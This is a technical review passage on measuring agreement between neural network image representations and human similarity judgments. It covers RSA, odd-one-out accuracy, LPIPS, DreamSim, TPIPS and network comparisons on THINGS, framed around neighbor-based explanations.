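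A network could get every comparison between categories right but order the ten images within each category at random. It would match people on all triplets that span two or three categories, and on a third of the rest by chance. Ignoring disagreement among people, its odd-one-out accuracy would be about 99.995 percent. But the image it places nearest to a given image would be the one people find most similar only one time in nine.

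RSA can also miss disagreement about similarity within categories. Only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs lie within a category. If people rate all of these as more similar than any pair from different categories, scrambling their order in an otherwise perfect ranking leaves Spearman's correlation above 0.999999.

With real data, nobody could detect the flaw from the overall score. It lowers the network's accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, while the noise ceiling for THINGS has a margin of error about 200 times as large. In THINGS, which has one photo per concept, it would not lower accuracy at all. A display like the one for the moth classifier searches only among photos with the predicted label, so it depends entirely on the order of photos within a label, which these scores don't capture.

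Real networks usually keep some order within categories, so the example is an extreme case. Wu and Khosla (2026) provide measurements in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, although they compared language models with one another, not with people. Their neighborhood-weighted RSA can count only the pairs in which one item is among the other's *k* nearest neighbors in either model. In a simulation with 20 points in five classes, they kept the class centers and shuffled the points within each class. Ordinary RSA was 0.93, but the score for nearest neighbors was −0.16. A low overall score can also hide agreement about nearest neighbors. When they rearranged the classes but left the points inside each class in place, ordinary RSA fell to 0.14 and the neighbor score was 1.00.

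In a comparison of 16 real language models on sentences from the web, ordinary RSA averaged about 0.53. The score was about 0.31 when the neighborhoods contained 20 percent of the sentences, and about 0.10 when they contained 0.5 percent. Part of this decline may be a statistical effect, since close neighbors differ so little in distance that small disturbances can reorder them. A neighbor display relies on the same order, so these disturbances can affect it too.

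In the same study, sharing a topic or meaning didn't by itself cause the drop. Agreement between the models was about the same within groups of 50 paraphrases (0.50) as across unrelated sentences (0.48). Agreement fell most among items that the models placed close together, which are the ones a neighbor search returns.

### Scores for the neighbors themselves

The simplest remedy is to compute odd-one-out accuracy only on triplets from a single category. The network with random order inside its categories would then score 33 percent, the same as guessing. Collecting one answer to each of the 12,000 within-category triplets would cost $60 at the half cent per triplet that THINGS workers earned. Collecting 25 answers to each, enough to estimate a noise ceiling, would cost $1,500.

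Top-*k* overlap is the share of the network's *k* nearest neighbors of a given image that are also among the *k* images people find most similar to it. If *k* is 3 and the two lists have one image in common, the overlap is 1/3. With nine candidates, that is no better than chance, because two random lists of three would also share one image on average. Overlap also ignores the order within each list, which matters when a display shows only the nearest neighbor. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) includes the measure, under the name mutual k-nearest neighbors, among the standard ways to compare models with brains.

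Correcting for chance and similar effects can change the conclusions. Larger models had seemed to be converging on similar representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for embedding width and the choice of layers, and found that the trend largely disappeared from the overall scores but persisted in the overlap of neighbors. This trend is separate from Wu and Khosla's question of whether models agree more on the whole layout than on neighborhoods, because agreement on neighbors can grow as models get larger and still be low.

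People can also compare the neighbors directly in a 2AFC task, with the new photo as the reference and its nearest neighbors from two spaces as the options. The score is the share of choices that go to each space, and 50 percent for both means that people have no overall preference. This uses a small number of judgments well, because people only look at photos that a system would display. Since the task can't show whether either option is a good match, researchers could also compare each neighbor with a random photo of the same class. If people choose a network's neighbors over the random photos only half the time, its order within the class is of no use to them.

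### How far the scores agree

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, examined 80 image models that had scores on 69 measures of similarity to human or monkey vision. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Some pairs of measures were negatively correlated, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

Across the 42 models with all the necessary scores, odd-one-out accuracy correlated more with similarity to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with the other measures of behavior or with similarity to the later area that responds to objects. A measure of whether models attend to the same parts of an image as people had no significant correlation with any of the others.

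Most of the 69 measures compare brain recordings or classification errors, so they differ in what they compare as well as in how they calculate the score. The low average correlation therefore doesn't mean that RSA and odd-one-out accuracy would usually disagree about the same judgments. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that human-likeness has several dimensions, but they say this assumes that all the measures are sound. Noise in the measures would also lower the correlations.

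Their study also shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the way scores are combined. Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models, averages the scores for brain activity and behavior. The behavioral scores vary more, so they explained 95 percent of the variation in the overall score, against 33 percent for the brain scores. The two models at the top of the ranking were only 71st and 75th on brain activity. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged the models' ranks on each measure instead of their scores, the new ranking correlated only 0.47 with the original.

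The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain activity with networks using both RSA and CKA, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. However, CKA produced higher scores than RSA in an area that processes objects and lower scores in early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to the few directions in which a space varies most. The same sensitivity would make CKA a poor test of the small differences between one moth and another.

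*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* argues that researchers have spent too much effort on formulas and that the choice of what to compare matters more. The 100-category example supports this argument, since within-category triplets expose the flaw that both accuracy and RSA hide. The paper also observes that the debate about formulas has no external standard for a good score. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes, as one such standard, preferring measures that separate models with different behavior. For neighbor-based explanations, the natural standard is whether people find the displayed neighbors similar.

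### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Even a high score on the right items doesn't show that a network uses the same features as people. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with networks known to be different. One network was trained normally on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a second network, a single pixel was added to every photo, at a location that indicated the category. This network learned to classify by the pixel alone. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it.

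The researchers had placed the pixels so that categories close together in the normal network also had pixels close together. On photos with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks. When the pixel locations had no relation to the normal network's distances, the score was much lower. The researchers call the false match a mimic effect. They also produced it with monkey brain recordings, where networks that relied on a small patch scored as high as networks trained on ordinary images.

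Real photos don't contain pixels arranged to copy a brain, so in a further experiment Dujmović and colleagues arranged the pixels by a simple hierarchy of categories, without consulting any brain data. They put the pixels for living things near one another and, within that group, put the pixels for faces near one another. With this arrangement, the score against human brain recordings matched that of a normal network. Many features follow such a hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and they differ from airplanes in all three, so a network that uses only texture could score well against people who use shape.

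These experiments didn't use similarity judgments, but RSA on judgments involves the same calculation and the same risk. Suppose moths that look alike also tend to rest on similar plants. A network that compares the leaves could then rank the photos much like people who compare the wings.

Low scores can mislead as well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed a difficult property, whether a sum was odd or even, looked less similar to each other by RSA than either did to a network that computed only simple features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have certain symmetries, networks that perform the same task equally well can have very different tables of similarities, and the table can drift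 during training. These results make a low score weaker evidence that two systems compute different things. A low score is still a problem for a neighbor display, because the search uses the distances whatever the network computes.

Defenders of RSA reply that it discards detail on purpose. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, note that the full table of distances captures what any linear readout could extract from a neural population, provided researchers first correct the distances so that noise is equal in all directions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) concedes that features irrelevant to a task can dominate both RSA and CKA, but argues that researchers can correct for them and recover a core geometry shared by networks that solve the same hard task.

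A more philosophical defense is that a representation is just a pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same pattern by definition represent the world in the same way, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the pattern changes with the test images, as it did when they removed the pixel. They also say their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se" and recommend using it to test specific hypotheses, for example by comparing a brain's table with one that luminance alone would produce.

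The defenders are partly right about neighbor-based explanations. The search depends only on distances, so if a network's distances match people's, people will find its neighbors similar, even if the network compared the leaves in moth photos rather than the wings. But the match lasts only as long as similar wings appear with similar leaves, and a moth photographed on a white wall could get a very odd neighbor.

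*Getting aligned on representational alignment* recommends using several measures rather than any single one, on varied data that include both natural images and controlled images that separate features that usually occur together. It also recommends testing on categories held out from any fitting. It notes that most measures give small differences within a space less weight than large ones, which is the wrong priority when every candidate is a moth. It also describes selecting the items on which two models disagree most and checking which model better matches people's judgments. To find out whether a network compares leaves or wings, a researcher could show people a moth with two candidates, one with matching wings on a different plant and one with different wings on the same plant.

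## How do LPIPS and DreamSim measure visual similarity?

A learned perceptual metric is an image distance built from neural network features and fitted to human judgments. The two best known are LPIPS, which measures small differences such as blur, and DreamSim, which measures larger ones such as a change of pose. Engineers often use them to check restored or generated images. Either can also rank training photos by their distance from a new photo, as a neighbor-based explanation requires.

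Researchers developed metrics like LPIPS and DreamSim because comparing images pixel by pixel is often a poor measure of how similar they look. Blurring a photo changes its appearance a lot but most of its pixel values only a little. Shifting a pattern of fine stripes sideways by one stripe leaves it looking almost the same, even though most of its pixel values change a lot.

### Half a million judgments of damaged patches

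Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS and its dataset, BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They took 64 by 64 pixel patches from photos and made two distorted versions of each. Mechanical Turk workers then chose the version closer to the original, a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task. The dataset has about 484,000 of these answers, which took roughly three seconds each. Patches that small show little of the scene, so people had to judge by color, texture and sharpness.

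The damage came from 425 kinds of distortion. Many were ordinary edits such as blur, noise, color shifts, warping and compression, alone or in pairs. Others were flaws that neural networks introduced when restoring corrupted images. The researchers also included the output of real programs that enlarge images, sharpen video, color black-and-white photos or fill in missing video frames. They used this last group only for testing, to see whether a metric fitted to artificial damage would work on the output of real software.

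People in a 2AFC task can decide what to pay attention to, so one person might judge by color and another by sharpness. To check that the answers reflected more than these choices, the researchers also ran a same-or-different test, which has a correct answer. Participants saw an original and a distorted copy for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and called 27.9 percent of these pairs identical. A good metric should give the smallest distances to the pairs people confuse most often. Metrics that did well on this test also tended to match the 2AFC answers well, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores.

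### From features to a distance

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is built on an existing image classifier, often AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. Each of these layers divides the image into a grid and outputs a list of numbers at every position, one per channel. Each channel responds to a particular visual pattern, such as an edge or a texture.

To compare two patches, we run both through the network and scale the list at every position to length 1. We then subtract the two lists at each position, multiply each difference by a weight for its channel, square the results and add them up. Averaging these sums over all the positions gives one number per layer, and the distance is the total over the layers:

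$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the reference and $x_0$ is the damaged version. Layer $l$ has a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list at position $(h, w)$, and $w_l$ is the list of channel weights. $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

This example uses a single position in a layer with two channels, whose weights are 1 and 0.5. The reference's list is (0.6, 0.8), and the two candidates' lists are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three lists already have Euclidean length 1.

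$$(1\cdot(0.6-0.8))^2+(0.5\cdot(0.8-0.6))^2=0.04+0.01=0.05$$

$$(1\cdot(0.6-1))^2+(0.5\cdot(0.8-0))^2=0.16+0.16=0.32$$

At this position, the first candidate is much closer to the reference. If both weights were 1, the results would be 0.08 and 0.80, each equal to 2 minus twice the cosine similarity between the two lists. LPIPS without its weights is therefore cosine similarity applied position by position, and the weights determine how much each channel counts.

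The weights are the only part of the distance that the researchers fitted to people's answers. The AlexNet version has 1,152 of them, and the classifier itself stays unchanged. During training, a small additional network uses the distances of the two damaged versions from the original to predict the probability that people will choose each one. Training reduces the cross-entropy between these predictions and the actual answers. The weights cannot be negative, and about half end up at exactly zero. Almost 80 percent are zero in the first layer, which detects the simplest patterns, compared with 28 percent in the fifth.

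### How close LPIPS comes to people

The table gives the percentage of people's answers that each method matched on test patches. SSIM (structural similarity) is a hand-designed formula that was a standard choice before LPIPS.

| Method | Artificial distortions | Output of real programs | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| AlexNet design, untrained | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
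| AlexNet, all weights equal | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, fitted weights) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, every layer retrained on BAPPS | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Another person | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Guessing would score 50. The 73.9 for people is the average chance that two people give the same answer. This is lower than a noise ceiling, so a metric could score above it. For example, if four of five people choose the same version, a metric that picks that version matches 80 percent of the answers, while two people drawn from such a group agree only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

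Most of the improvement over SSIM comes from AlexNet's original training, which was for classifying images rather than judging similarity. An untrained network barely beats SSIM, training on classification adds 4.6 points, and fitting the weights adds only 0.9. Classification labels aren't essential, since a network trained without labels, which Zhang and colleagues took from work on image generation, scored 68.4.

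Retraining every layer on BAPPS improved the score on artificial distortions but lowered the score on real programs below the untouched AlexNet's. Fitting only the channel weights was safer, improving 11 of the 12 scores on real programs across three networks and four types of program.

### Better classifiers can make worse metrics

Zhang and colleagues concluded that networks that are good at recognizing things are also good at measuring similarity. AlexNet was already outdated as a classifier, so replacing it with a more accurate one seemed likely to improve LPIPS.

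In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) tested whether features from more accurate classifiers agree better with human similarity judgments. They compared 722 classifiers that differed in design, size and training. They trained the classifiers on ImageNet photos shrunk to match the BAPPS patches, then used their features to measure similarity, weighting all channels equally. Agreement with people rose with accuracy at first, then fell. The best metrics came from classifiers that labeled 20 to 40 percent of photos correctly. For standard networks past the peak, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.84.

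ResNet-18 classified 52.0 percent of the photos correctly and matched 68.5 percent of people's answers. EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3 percent of the photos correctly but matched only 67.2 percent of the answers, fewer than AlexNet did. Stopping training early usually improved agreement with people. The 200-layer ResNet-200's score rose from 67.6 to 69.5 percent when the researchers stopped training after a few passes through the data. A six-layer network, also stopped early, reached 70.2 percent once they averaged its features over the whole patch before comparing them. That equals the best score Zhang and colleagues obtained by training on BAPPS itself, although this network had never been trained on similarity judgments.

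These differences are larger than the 0.9 points that LPIPS gains from its fitted weights. Their cause is still unknown. Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's agreement with people and its sensitivity to distortions. This counts against the explanation that good classifiers agree less with people because they learn to ignore blur and noise, which don't change what a photo shows. The decline also remained when they tried other distance formulas and looked for the best single layer in each network. Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between the six-layer and 200-layer networks but didn't close it.

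The result shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee human-like similarity, even on simple comparisons. It applies only to classifiers trained on ImageNet and to distorted copies of the same image patch. BAPPS doesn't compare different moths, so the result doesn't show that an accurate moth classifier must rate moths as similar when people wouldn't.

### Generated images that people agree about

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed *DreamSim* to measure differences larger than the distortions in BAPPS but smaller than the differences between kinds of object in THINGS. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make 100,000 triplets of images. Each triplet came from one prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category, so its images showed the same kind of thing but varied in pose, viewpoint, color, shape or number of items.

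Participants saw a reference image and chose which of two other images was more similar to it. The researchers wanted quick judgments that almost everyone shares, so they collected votes in ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed with the earlier votes. They also discarded all answers from the roughly one-fifth of participants who failed at least one check question, in which one of the options was the reference itself. The final dataset, NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity), has 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

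This filter is strict. If 60 percent of people would choose one image and 40 percent the other, seven voters have only a 3 percent chance of all agreeing (0.6⁷ + 0.4⁷). If 95 percent would choose the same image, the chance is 70 percent. NIGHTS therefore consists mostly of comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees.

### How DreamSim combines three networks

DreamSim runs each image through three general-purpose networks. DINO learned from images without labels, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP. DreamSim joins the three embeddings into one list of 1,792 numbers, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Unlike LPIPS, it compares whole images, so two photos of the same object can be close even if the object is in a different place in each.

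The researchers then tuned the networks on about 16,000 of the triplets. The networks have far too many parameters to adjust freely with so few examples, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and adds small trainable corrections to them. The corrections amounted to about 0.67 percent of each network's parameters. The training penalty for one triplet is

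$$\mathcal{L}=\max\bigl(0,\;0.05-(d_{\text{rejected}}-d_{\text{chosen}})\bigr)$$

where $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distance from the reference to the image people chose, and $d_{\text{rejected}}$ is the distance to the other one. Suppose these distances are 0.28 and 0.30. The order is correct, but the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the required 0.05, so the penalty is 0.03. If the distances were the other way around, the penalty would be 0.07. Once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05, the penalty is zero and the triplet has no further effect on training.

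On 2,120 triplets held out for testing, DreamSim made the same choice as people 96.16 percent of the time:

| Distance | Agreement on NIGHTS (%) |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS | 70.7 |
| CLIP | 83.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 |
| DINO | 90.1 |
| Three networks joined, not tuned | 90.8 |
| OpenCLIP alone, tuned | 95.5 |
| DreamSim (three networks joined and tuned) | 96.2 |

Tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the original networks. Joining three networks added less than a point to the best single network's score, both before and after tuning. The same tuning improved agreement with human judgments on BAPPS but lowered it on THINGS, so the gain also depends on which comparisons are used for scoring.

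### Why 96 percent on NIGHTS is not better than 67 percent on THINGS

DreamSim's 96 percent on NIGHTS can't be compared with the noise ceiling of about 67 percent on THINGS. THINGS includes triplets on which people disagree, which lowers its ceiling. Fu and colleagues removed the disagreements they found in NIGHTS before computing any score, so a perfect predictor would reach 100 percent. Guessing also scores higher on NIGHTS, at 50 percent compared with 33 percent on THINGS.

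In the second round of voting, about 80 percent of the usable votes matched the vote from the first round. The researchers discarded the triplets on which the two votes differed, which were roughly one in five of the originals. Filtering THINGS in the same way would also move its ceiling close to 100 percent.

The meaning of a score depends heavily on the dataset. For example, LPIPS scored 69.8 percent on BAPPS, about four points below the agreement between two people, and 70.7 percent on NIGHTS, more than 29 points below a perfect score.

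The filter also makes the 96 percent score less useful for judging neighbor-based explanations. Among photos of similar moths, one person might match by wing pattern and another by pose. Such comparisons would rarely remain after ten rounds of voting, so the score is little evidence of how well DreamSim handles them.

### What drives DreamSim's choices

Fu and colleagues tested which image properties affect DreamSim's choices by altering the test images and checking how often the choices changed. Removing color, shading or structure changed more choices than flipping the reference left to right, which had little effect. Replacing the main object with random noise, while leaving its outline visible, changed more choices than doing the same to the background.

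The researchers also compared several metrics with simple rules on 10,000 random triplets of everyday photos. One rule picked the image whose overall colors were closest to the reference's. LPIPS agreed with this rule 65.3 percent of the time, DreamSim 58.4 percent and OpenCLIP 54.1 percent. Unrelated choices would agree 50 percent of the time, so DreamSim depends on color less than LPIPS but more than OpenCLIP. Another rule, based on which objects appear in the photos and how much space they fill, agreed with DreamSim 58.7 percent of the time and with LPIPS 53.8 percent. These tests describe only the metrics, and the researchers note that people may be sensitive to other attributes.

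Another of their experiments comes closer to a neighbor display. Participants saw a query image with one neighbor from each of five metrics and picked the most similar. If they had no preference, each metric would get 20 percent of the choices. People chose DreamSim's neighbors most often in both image collections tested. On sketches, cartoons and other renditions of objects, DreamSim got 36.8 percent of the choices and OpenCLIP got 28.7 percent. On everyday photos, DreamSim got 33.6 percent and DINO got 28.1 percent. In each collection, though, more than 60 percent of the choices went to other metrics' neighbors.

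When researchers used DreamSim to label images by their nearest neighbors, a common error was a neighbor that looked like the query but belonged to a different category. For sketch queries, DreamSim sometimes returned photos with white or gray backgrounds, which resembled the paper more than the drawing on it.

### Where the metrics stand now

New metrics are still usually compared with LPIPS and DreamSim. Some of them keep the approach of LPIPS but change its parts. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) report in *CLPIPS* that Ghildyal and colleagues improved metrics for low-level differences in 2025 by using features from foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as CLIP. This is compatible with the decline that Kumar and colleagues observed, since they tested only classifiers trained on ImageNet. The CLPIPS metric keeps AlexNet's features and refits only the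 weights that combine them, using rankings from 20 people. It matches human rankings better than the original LPIPS.

Other researchers question whether a single distance is enough. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer depends on whether color or shape matters, and neither LPIPS nor DreamSim lets users specify which. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) added that option in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. They showed people about 24,000 triplets of generated images and asked for the odd one out, both overall and separately for each of several aspects, such as lighting, pose or background. They collected about a million votes.

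TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity) is a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, tuned on the votes. It measures similarity in whatever respect the user describes. On test triplets, LPIPS matched 46.2 percent of the votes, DreamSim 50.5 percent and TPIPS about 65 percent, while guessing would match 33.3 percent. The test puts LPIPS and DreamSim at a disadvantage because they must give the same answer whether the question concerns lighting or pose.

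Two people agreed 67.5 percent of the time, which is close to the THINGS ceiling only by coincidence. A perfect predictor could exceed this rate, as it could the 73.9 percent agreement rate between two people for BAPPS.

A metric like TPIPS could rank moths by wing pattern, but the leaf behind them might still affect the ranking, because the metric can't fully separate one aspect of an image from another. When Wang and colleagues had TPIPS compare images only by the number of objects, it still rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. TPIPS also takes much more computation to run than LPIPS or DreamSim, and a search needs a separate index of embeddings for each aspect.

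*UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, October 2026) tested the metrics on a different kind of judgment, which of two edits changed an image more. Its slider is meant to change an image by equal amounts at each step, so it needs a distance that grows in proportion to visible change. The researchers showed 15 people an original image with two edited versions and asked which edit had changed it more. They used 538 judgments to estimate how large each edit looked to people, then compared these estimates with each metric's distances. The rank correlations were 0.856 for TPIPS, 0.855 for DreamSim, 0.827 for LPIPS and 0.802 for CLIP.

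TPIPS and DreamSim were effectively tied. The researchers chose DreamSim because it runs efficiently and produced the best slider when they trained with each metric in turn. The lead over LPIPS is small for a study of only 15 scenes. The study was also about how much one image had changed, rather than which of several photos looks most like a new one. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues describe a case in which DreamSim's distance misled them. They wanted to inflate a ball in small steps. At one step, DreamSim's distance matched the expected amount of change because a white patch on the ball had turned red, although the ball was still flat.

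### What each metric suits

LPIPS works best for comparing versions of the same image, such as a photo before and after compression. It compares features at matching positions, so the two images need to line up. If the moth in one photo faces left and the moth in another faces right, LPIPS compares a wing in one with the background in the other. DreamSim suits comparisons between different images when layout, pose, color and main object matter and an ordinary viewer's first impression is the right standard.

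Neither metric is a good measure of similarity as experts judge it. Radiologists may consider two chest scans alike because both show the same small nodule, even if the patients differ in build and posture. LPIPS averages differences over all positions, so a small but important detail can have little effect on the score. Suppose only one of two scans shows a nodule, which covers 1 percent of the positions in a layer and produces a difference of 0.32 at each, while slight differences in posture produce 0.05 everywhere else. The nodule then adds 0.0032 to the layer's average, and posture adds about 0.05, roughly 15 times as much. *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, a 2026 survey of such measures, makes the general point that LPIPS measures perceptual similarity rather than usefulness for a task.

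DreamSim doesn't average over positions as LPIPS does, but nothing in its training taught it to give a nodule extra weight. Its training dataset, NIGHTS, contains generated pictures of everyday categories, which people recruited online judged at a glance. A metric for radiology would need judgments from radiologists, who might well disagree about which features of a scan matter most.

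## Which networks agree most with people?

Researchers fitted LPIPS and DreamSim to people's judgments, but most networks that could supply neighbors for an explanation learned from labels, captions or unlabeled images. To find out which of these networks agree most with people, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored dozens of them on the THINGS odd-one-out choices, then checked the results on the on-screen arrangements that Cichy and King had each collected.

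Many of the networks were classifiers trained on ImageNet. Others were self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabeled images, or were image-text networks such as CLIP. The researchers also included a very large classifier trained on JFT-3B, a private collection of about three billion images.

### Better classifiers don't agree more

Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices was only 0.099. The better ImageNet classifiers did do much better on triplets whose answers came from the category groups of CIFAR-100, a standard image set, rather than from people.

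The table gives some scores on THINGS, where guessing scores 33.3 percent and the noise ceiling is about 67 percent. The last column shows the score after applying a linear map fitted to other THINGS choices.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Odd-one-out accuracy, unadjusted (%) | After a linear map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labels | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| NASNet-L | Labels | 80.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
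| ResNet-50, cosine version | Labels | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Jigsaw | No labels | 48.6 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
| SwAV | No labels | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| SimCLR | No labels | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |

NASNet-L is 24 points more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, but its agreement with people is only about one point higher. Network designs with the same training objective (the quantity that training optimizes) agreed with people about equally, even when their accuracy differed widely. The number of parameters also made no visible difference.

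Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. A version of ResNet-50 that computes its class scores from cosines matched 52.8 percent of people's choices. Another version used label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct label a probability slightly below 1, and matched 45.8 percent. The two versions have the same design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

Among the self-supervised networks, those that use contrastive learning agreed with people more than those that don't. Contrastive learning trains a network to pull two altered copies of one photo together and push different photos apart. SimCLR learns this way, and it agreed with people more than SwAV, which doesn't push individual photos apart, even though SwAV does better on ImageNet.

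CLIP ViT-L/14's unadjusted score is lower than AlexNet's, but after a linear map it is almost seven points higher. CLIP's embedding contains the information people use, but its raw distances don't weight that information as people do. The image-text networks and the JFT-3B classifier best capture human-like similarity, all scoring between 60 and 61.5 percent after a linear map, which is about 80 percent of the attainable range. For a system that searches the original embedding, the unadjusted scores matter more, and an ordinary ResNet-50 can beat a far more capable network on those.

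Networks trained on EcoSet, another collection of labeled photos, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet, even though EcoSet was designed to bring networks closer to human perception.

### What networks and people rely on

Muttenthaler and colleagues also examined which kinds of objects caused the disagreements. They kept only the triplets that VICE, the model fitted to people's choices, predicts correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then sorted these triplets by the VICE dimension that contributed most to the pair people chose.

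Networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on sports-related and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. This is plausible because a crown and a throne look nothing alike, and people connect them through knowledge of kings. The ranking of networks also depended on the concept. Without a map, ResNets trained with cosines were the best on vehicles and image-text networks were among the worst, while on one animal dimension ImageNet networks did worst.

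Mahner and colleagues compared the properties behind people's choices with those behind a network's. They computed the odd one out for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, in each of 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 THINGS photos. They then applied VICE to both sets of choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Although the counts were similar, most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, whereas most of the network's were visual, such as "round" or "stringy", or mixed meaning with appearance, such as "green and organic". Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. A network and a person could therefore both pair a cucumber with a lettuce, the person because both are vegetables and the network partly because both are green. They would be more likely to disagree if the third item were a green bottle.

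In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 162 image networks. They broke each network's similarities into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. They showed people the 64 photos that scored highest on a dimension and asked what the photos had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78 percent of cases for the dimensions most peculiar to one network, compared with 4 percent for the most widely shared dimensions. Most of the shared dimensions involved meaning. Networks with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better.

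The dimensions peculiar to a network contributed as much to its similarities as the shared ones did, which limits how encouraging this result is for neighbor-based explanations. A search for the nearest photo uses the whole embedding, so two moth photos could be close because of a property that no other network represents and no person can name.

Researchers have also used embeddings to predict dimensions derived from people's similarity judgments. For each of the 49 dimensions that SPoSE found in the first THINGS release, they fitted a formula to estimate a new photo's score from a network's embedding, such as how "metal" or "animal-related" the photo is. They then computed similarities from these estimates. The best of the 53 networks they tried were all versions of CLIP.

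For 48 photos of objects from categories not in THINGS, combining eight networks' estimates of the 49 dimensions gave similarities that correlated with people's at 0.898. When people rated the photos on those dimensions instead, the correlation was 0.838. For varied objects, networks can therefore supply nearly everything needed to reproduce average human similarity judgments, once researchers have found the right dimensions from millions of human choices.

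### From broad kinds to single objects

The same method did badly on Peterson's sets of photos, each of which covers a single kind of thing, such as furniture or vegetables. No network's correlation with people's ratings exceeded 0.541. THINGS contains few comparisons within a kind, so dimensions fitted to it mostly separate one kind from another. A dimension such as "animal-related" is of no use for comparing photos that all show animals.

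*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test than RSA to see whether agreement extends below broad categories. RSA requires knowing which items in the two tables are the same. The researchers hid this information and had a computer match the items from the distances alone.

Suppose that in people's judgments, the distance from dog to wolf is 1, from wolf to chair 4, and from dog to chair 5. In a network's table, with the names hidden, X and Y are 1 apart, Y and Z are 4 apart, and X and Z are 5 apart. All the distances agree if we match the dog with X, the wolf with Y and the chair with Z. This match is correct if X is the network's dog. But if the network places the dog nearer to the chair than the wolf is, then X is its wolf. The match then swaps the two animals, though it still identifies the chair and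 puts each animal in the right category.

The researchers ran this test on all 1,854 THINGS objects with 27 networks, three of them untrained. The computer searched for the matching with the smallest total mismatch in distances. It correctly matched about 20 percent of the objects for the best versions of CLIP, and 26.2 percent for one version, compared with about 0.05 percent expected by chance. Some classifiers reached about 10 percent. Self-supervised networks did no better than chance, and in one case no objects were matched correctly.

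The networks differed much less on RSA. Most classifiers and contrastive self-supervised networks correlated with human judgments at about 0.4, and CLIP networks at about 0.5. The contrastive networks' moderate scores seem to come from capturing broad categories. When the researchers clustered the embeddings, these networks recovered categories such as animals and vehicles about as well as classifiers did.

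Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language, in labels or captions, helps networks learn finer distinctions. The amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation, because a network trained on a billion unlabeled Instagram images also failed. But many classifiers and some CLIP networks were also near chance with the best-fitting match. They did better only when the researchers picked the most accurate match the search had found, which requires knowing the answers.

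The researchers also used only one photo of each object, so "fine" in this study means telling a wolf from a dog. On the Levels dataset, which includes closer comparisons, self-supervised networks matched people best on fine-grained semantic categories. Someone choosing a network to compare moths can't rely on either ranking and would have to test candidates on moths.

### A language model's embeddings and its answers

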